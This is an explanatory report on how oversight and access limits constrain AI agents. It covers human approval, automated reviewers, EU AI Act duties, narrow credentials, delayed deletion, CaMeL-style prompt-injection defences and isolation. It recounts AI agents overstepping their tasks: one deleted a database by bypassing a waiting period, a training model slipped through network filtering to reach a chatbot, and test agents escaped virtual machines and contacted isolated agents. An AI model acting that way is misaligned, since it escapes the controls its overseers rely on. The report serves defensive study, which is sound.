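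Other harms lasted long enough for people to intervene. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of a security alert, but the alert came three days after the agents first overstepped. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended on 13 July, and Anthropic found its earliest break-in about three months late.

In these slower cases, the people in charge had plenty of time to intervene but did not know they needed to. OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the hacking test two weeks before the attack but let the test continue. A stop button would have helped only if someone had judged the alert differently.

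Software can give reviewers more time. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours, so a customer who notices one the next morning can still cancel it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends such recovery points so that people don't have to catch every problem before approving an action. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that developers who watch and interrupt their agents read approval requests less closely. If so, combining the two forms of oversight would add less protection than a company might expect.

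Recovery points can restore files and databases, but they can't undo a leak of confidential information. If the office agent sends the customer list to a stranger, a company that reviews the agent's actions that evening can only find out whom to warn.

### Automated reviewers

Some products now let another model handle routine approvals. Claude Code began doing this by default for many subscribers in August 2026. In the test with 1,053 people, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding their review would have helped very little.

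The results were worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, it would block about four of the five harmful actions in the example of 1,000, along with about four harmless ones. That is much better than a reviewer who has stopped reading, but Anthropic says it may be worse than careful approval by a person, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

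Passing suspicious actions to a person may not solve the problem either. In one group in Yan's study, a model handled the routine requests and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and participants approved 46% of them.

### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants and safety components in the running of road traffic or of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A tool that scores CVs would normally fall within the definition, while the accounts agent probably would not. Companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

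- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Human oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organisations using a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

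These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

The Act covers overseers' understanding, authority and ability to stop or reverse an action, but it sets no minimum for how many harmful actions they must catch. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still have them approve most of the harmful requests they see. Awareness of automation bias alone may not change much. After their first three tasks, Dissanayake's programmers saw how their code had performed. They fixed 51% of hidden errors in the second half, up from 28% in the first, but they were still about as confident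 when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Where oversight works, and how to test it

The evidence that human oversight limits harm is strongest when reviewers make a small number of decisions that they understand and that the agent can't carry out alone. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the overreach when they read 18 plain descriptions. An open-source maintainer prevented harm by rejecting malicious code that one of AISI's agents had submitted, because the maintainer knew the project and the code couldn't do harm without the maintainer's approval. People also respond well to failures they can see.

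Human oversight prevents little harm when a tired user is asked to approve a fiftieth raw command, or when a manager reads a fluent summary written by a hijacked agent. It prevents none if the software running the agent doesn't wait for the person's answer before acting. An accounts department that uses an agent would therefore do better to ask its clerk to approve only payments, and to show the supplier's previous bank details next to each one.

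All of these experiments used simulated work or short sessions, or showed people harmful requests far more often than they would normally see them. A more decisive test would plant harmful requests in the ordinary work of many companies for several months, with the harness blocking the planted actions even if somebody approved them. Researchers would randomly assign each office to use ordinary prompts, prompts that explain the consequences, or an automated reviewer with or without a person behind it. They would count the harmful actions that got past review, the harmless ones that were refused, and the hours spent on review.

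Such a trial would need about 130 planted requests per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing reviewers who catch 14% of harmful requests from those who catch 28%. If 5 requests in 1,000 are planted, each group would have to review 26,000 requests. A hundred offices, each handling four payments a day, would take about three months to produce that many, and the trial would take longer if the same clerks tend to make the same mistakes. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, so the method would be familiar to them.

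## Whether limits on access can hold

Ordinary software enforces a spending limit, so the limit works even when nobody is available to review an approval request or the model fails to recognise a hostile email. But a limit has to cover every way the agent could take the same action, and one strict enough to be safe may stop the agent from doing its job.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

In practice, least privilege depends mostly on the credentials that the harness holds. A company can limit how long these credentials last. If the accounts department's harness issues a key that expires after five minutes, somebody who finds it in a log next week can't use it. A hijacked agent can still misuse the key during those five minutes, so the company also needs to limit what the key gives access to.

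Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database that an agent deleted, already offered narrower credentials. According to Abdelwahab, a customer could create a key for a whole account, for one workspace, or for a single project and even one environment within it, such as the staging copy. Customers could also let an outside app act for them with specific permissions. The key the agent found opened the whole account. Railway admits that its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced an overly powerful key.

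Railway's MCP server issues short-lived keys instead of leaving keys on the customer's disk, and it lets the customer choose which projects the agent may reach. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Each agent can also have its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against long-lived keys that several agents share. If the accounts agent and a sales agent use one login, the company can't cut off one without cutting off the other. Aaron Rose of Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own account, permissions and live audit trail. A separate account lets the company give the agent less access than the employee it works for, though it doesn't block harmful actions by itself.

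Goel tested several simple restrictions on an agent built on GPT-5.1, with ten runs before each change and ten after. An unsafe run was one in which the agent went beyond its task, for instance by reading a secret:

| Change | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 40% | 0% | 70%, then 60% |
| Remove secrets from the machine's settings | 100% | 0% | 100% both times |
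| Check scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% | 100% both times |
| Filter hostile instructions out of files | 90% | 50% | 100% both times |

The filter did worst because it had to distinguish hostile text from text the agent needed. It was also the slowest, adding about 54 minutes as the agent kept retrying, compared with 23 seconds for removing the secrets. With only ten runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%.

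### Deletions that wait 48 hours

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them on its website, but carried them out immediately when a program requested them. Another customer lost a database volume this way on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

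Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions requested by programs would also wait 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay applies to every request, so the software doesn't need to distinguish between an agent acting in error, a thief and a careless engineer.

The delay before deletion can be a nuisance. In the forum thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer had removed a program and wanted to install a fresh copy, but the old volume still counted towards their allowance. Customers can't force the deletion themselves, which is part of the protection, because an agent with a customer's key could otherwise force it too.

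Somebody also has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the data may be gone. A longer delay before permanent deletion would help, though the host would have to store unwanted data for longer. The delay covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so the company still needs separate backups in case an agent empties the tables inside a database.

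Other hosts don't necessarily offer the same protection. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, the instructions for a similar command, warns that deletion is permanent.

### The most that an agent can lose

A company can work out in advance the most money that its agent could pay out wrongly:

maximum loss = limit per action × actions per minute × minutes until stopped

Suppose the accounts agent can pay up to £50 at a time and make ten payments a minute, and the company needs 30 minutes to stop it. The company can lose at most £50 × 10 × 30 = £15,000. Halving the payment limit, the payment rate or the time needed to stop the agent would halve this maximum loss.

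The company can set the first two numbers in software, but usually has to guess the third. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 suggests how wrong that guess can be. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring detected an agent's forbidden internet access within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop then failed, and a person ended the run about two and a half hours later. At the accounts agent's rates, a delay of 150 minutes would raise the maximum loss to £75,000. If the agent went wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, the maximum loss would be £1.89 million.

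A fixed budget limits how much an agent can lose, however long it runs. If the account behind the payment tool holds £2,000 and can't go overdrawn, the agent can lose at most £2,000. Legitimate payments will sometimes have to wait until somebody adds money, but a company that sets up automatic top-ups loses most of the protection.

The formula leaves out several kinds of harm:

- **Leaked data.** Software can limit how many customer records an agent reads per minute, but no fixed price applies to a leaked record. One password could be worth more to a thief than the whole customer list.
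- **Knock-on effects.** If the agent pays the wrong company, the real supplier may stop deliveries, and a factory could lose a week's production over a £50 payment.
- **Other agents.** Ten agents with the same limits could together lose £150,000 in half an hour, and they may all make the same mistake if they share a model.
- **Actions without a size limit.** A rate limit does nothing to stop a single command that deletes a whole database.

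### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

A £50 limit doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the accounts agent from choosing who gets the £50. CaMeL, proposed in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep outsiders' text from determining what an agent does. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of having one model plan the work and another read the untrusted text.

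Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together. If the manager asked the accounts agent to pay a paper supplier's latest invoice, the process would look like this:

1. The planning model receives the manager's request but no emails. It writes a short program: find the latest invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the mail search returns the invoice, the software labels it with where it came from and who may read it.
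3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the amount and account number. Both values keep a label showing that they came from an email.
4. Before the payment, a checker examines the requested tool, the values and their labels. If the company's rule says that account numbers must come from its own supplier records, the checker refuses, because this one came from an email.

Suppose the invoice also contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the model that reads the invoice, but that model can't send anything, and the program contains no step that does. Unlike training or filtering, this defence works even when nobody recognises the text as hostile.

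The email can still change the values that the reading model extracts. If the company had allowed account numbers from emails, a fraudster could have replaced the supplier's number with another. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether somebody has written the right rules.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes some jobs very difficult. If the manager says "do what Anna asks in her email", the planning model can't write the steps in advance because they depend on what the email says. Letting the email add steps would allow outside text to control the agent's actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

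### What CaMeL costs, and its successors

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences and had a "comparatively modest utility cost", according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that also generates new attacks, found a much larger cost with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 63.2% | 28.1% |
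| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| Newly generated attacks that succeeded | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, lightweight model. CaMeL needs a planning model that can write a correct program without seeing the data, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's disadvantage will shrink as models get better at planning and coding. That is plausible, but better coding won't help with a request like the one about Anna's email, where the necessary information isn't available when the model writes the plan.

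Another test used attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions, for example by imitating the marks that separate one record from the next. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. Separating the model that plans from the model that reads lowered the rate to 25.0%, and adding rules about where data could go lowered it only slightly further, to 23.1%.

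Only a strict version of CaMeL, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped all the attacks. For example, the program might pay an invoice today if an email calls it overdue, and next month otherwise. Even if the account number and amount come from the company's own records, the email's author has decided when the money leaves, and the strict version takes account of that. The researchers warn that complete rules are much harder to write for real workplaces, so this result shows what good rules can achieve rather than what a typical company would get.

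Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness. CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so an agent may do an hour's work before the checker refuses the last step for lack of an approval. Their CaMeLoT system checks the whole program before any tool runs. It maps the paths that the program could take and tests each rule against all of them. One of its rules is:

AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

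"AG" means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" marks a value that came from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment with a tainted recipient or amount. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model gets an example of the failure and can write another plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops, and it leaves checks that depend on actual values to CaMeL.

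*Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the original design to groups of agents. If one agent reads a database and reports to another, both treat the database's contents as untrusted, so an instruction hidden there can't direct either of them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a less ambitious design in which the model only proposes actions. The surrounding software decides whether to allow them and keeps a record that people can replay. Jin and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

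### Browsers and command lines

CaMeL's checker can examine an account number because the payment tool has a separate field for it. But a browser tool may offer only "click" and "type", so software that sees only the tool call may not be able to distinguish a harmless click from a harmful one.

A command line creates a similar problem. The PocketOS agent, for example, used one to bypass the waiting period on Railway's website. People who favour better models can reasonably argue that narrow permissions become almost meaningless once an agent has a tool this general.

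But a company can put the limit in the system that receives the request. Railway's 48-hour delay now applies whether the request comes from its website, a command line or an agent's custom tool. A supplier could offer a login that allows an agent to download invoices but not change an address. The supplier's system controls what each click does, so the limit would apply even to an agent with a general-purpose browser. The accounts department can't make every supplier offer such a login, though, and an agent with a full login remains hard to restrict.

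Another way is to restrict the agent's environment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" where OpenAI's agents can use browsers, operate computers and run code on stored web pages. Agents there can click on anything without affecting a live site. OpenAI says its models don't need the live internet for training or for most evaluations. An agent that has to pay a real supplier does need it, so the objection still applies to that agent.

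### OpenAI's pause and what its tests found

An offline environment protects outsiders only if the agent can't leave it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was supposed to find information about a blog post's author. Its search tool returned unrelated results, and the network blocked its attempts to reach other search engines. The model then found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the model sent 18 more questions after a test question worked.

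These questions did no reported damage, but OpenAI had based its case for safety partly on the model being unable to reach the live internet. It stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. OpenAI said that before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing what its agents had done on US government websites. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes the pause as the company's second in three months.

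OpenAI ended its pause in frontier training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it resumed after 11 days, counted from the incident, not the announcement. It said it would not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. It also kept the ban on live internet access during frontier training, and reaffirmed the ban on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

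Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from the new environment, which still had some outside connections to services for measurements, logs and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the physical computer, and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

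OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and found no easy route to the internet that its monitors would have missed. The test is somewhat credible because OpenAI used its strongest models and disclosed many failures. But two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

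Complete separation would be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that physically disconnecting AI data centres would require stationing research staff at sites around the world. He doubts that the extra security would be worth it. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", even without physically disconnecting its data centres.

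### Which limits are worth their cost

The case for delayed deletion and fixed budgets is strongest, although nobody has published a large trial of either. Their protection follows from how they work, provided that the software enforces them on every route an agent could use to delete data or spend money. A host pays for two extra days of storage and an accounts department accepts some late payments, but both are minor compared with losing a database or emptying a bank account.

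Goel's small tests support the use of narrow credentials, and the PocketOS case shows what can happen without them. Such credentials take work to set up and maintain, and if they are too narrow, they can block a legitimate task.

Benchmarks provide good evidence that CaMeL protects agents against hostile instructions, but its drawbacks vary too much to recommend it for every agent. It suits tasks with predictable steps, such as paying a monthly invoice. For an open-ended task, the company might do better to give the agent a less restrictive design and remove its access to private data or payments.

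Isolation is useful, but the OpenAI tests are a strong reason not to rely on it alone with the most capable models. Each connection that people need for their work is another possible way out for an agent. OpenAI now combines isolation with monitoring and training. If all three fail, limits on what an agent can reach still matter.

Some critical systems can't rely on the easiest limits, such as delaying an agent's actions or making them reversible. A hospital can delay deleting records for 48 hours, but a grid operator can't wait that long to disconnect an overloaded line, and nobody can undo a chemical release. Where a physical action is urgent or irreversible, an agent that only needs sensor readings should not have credentials for the controls.
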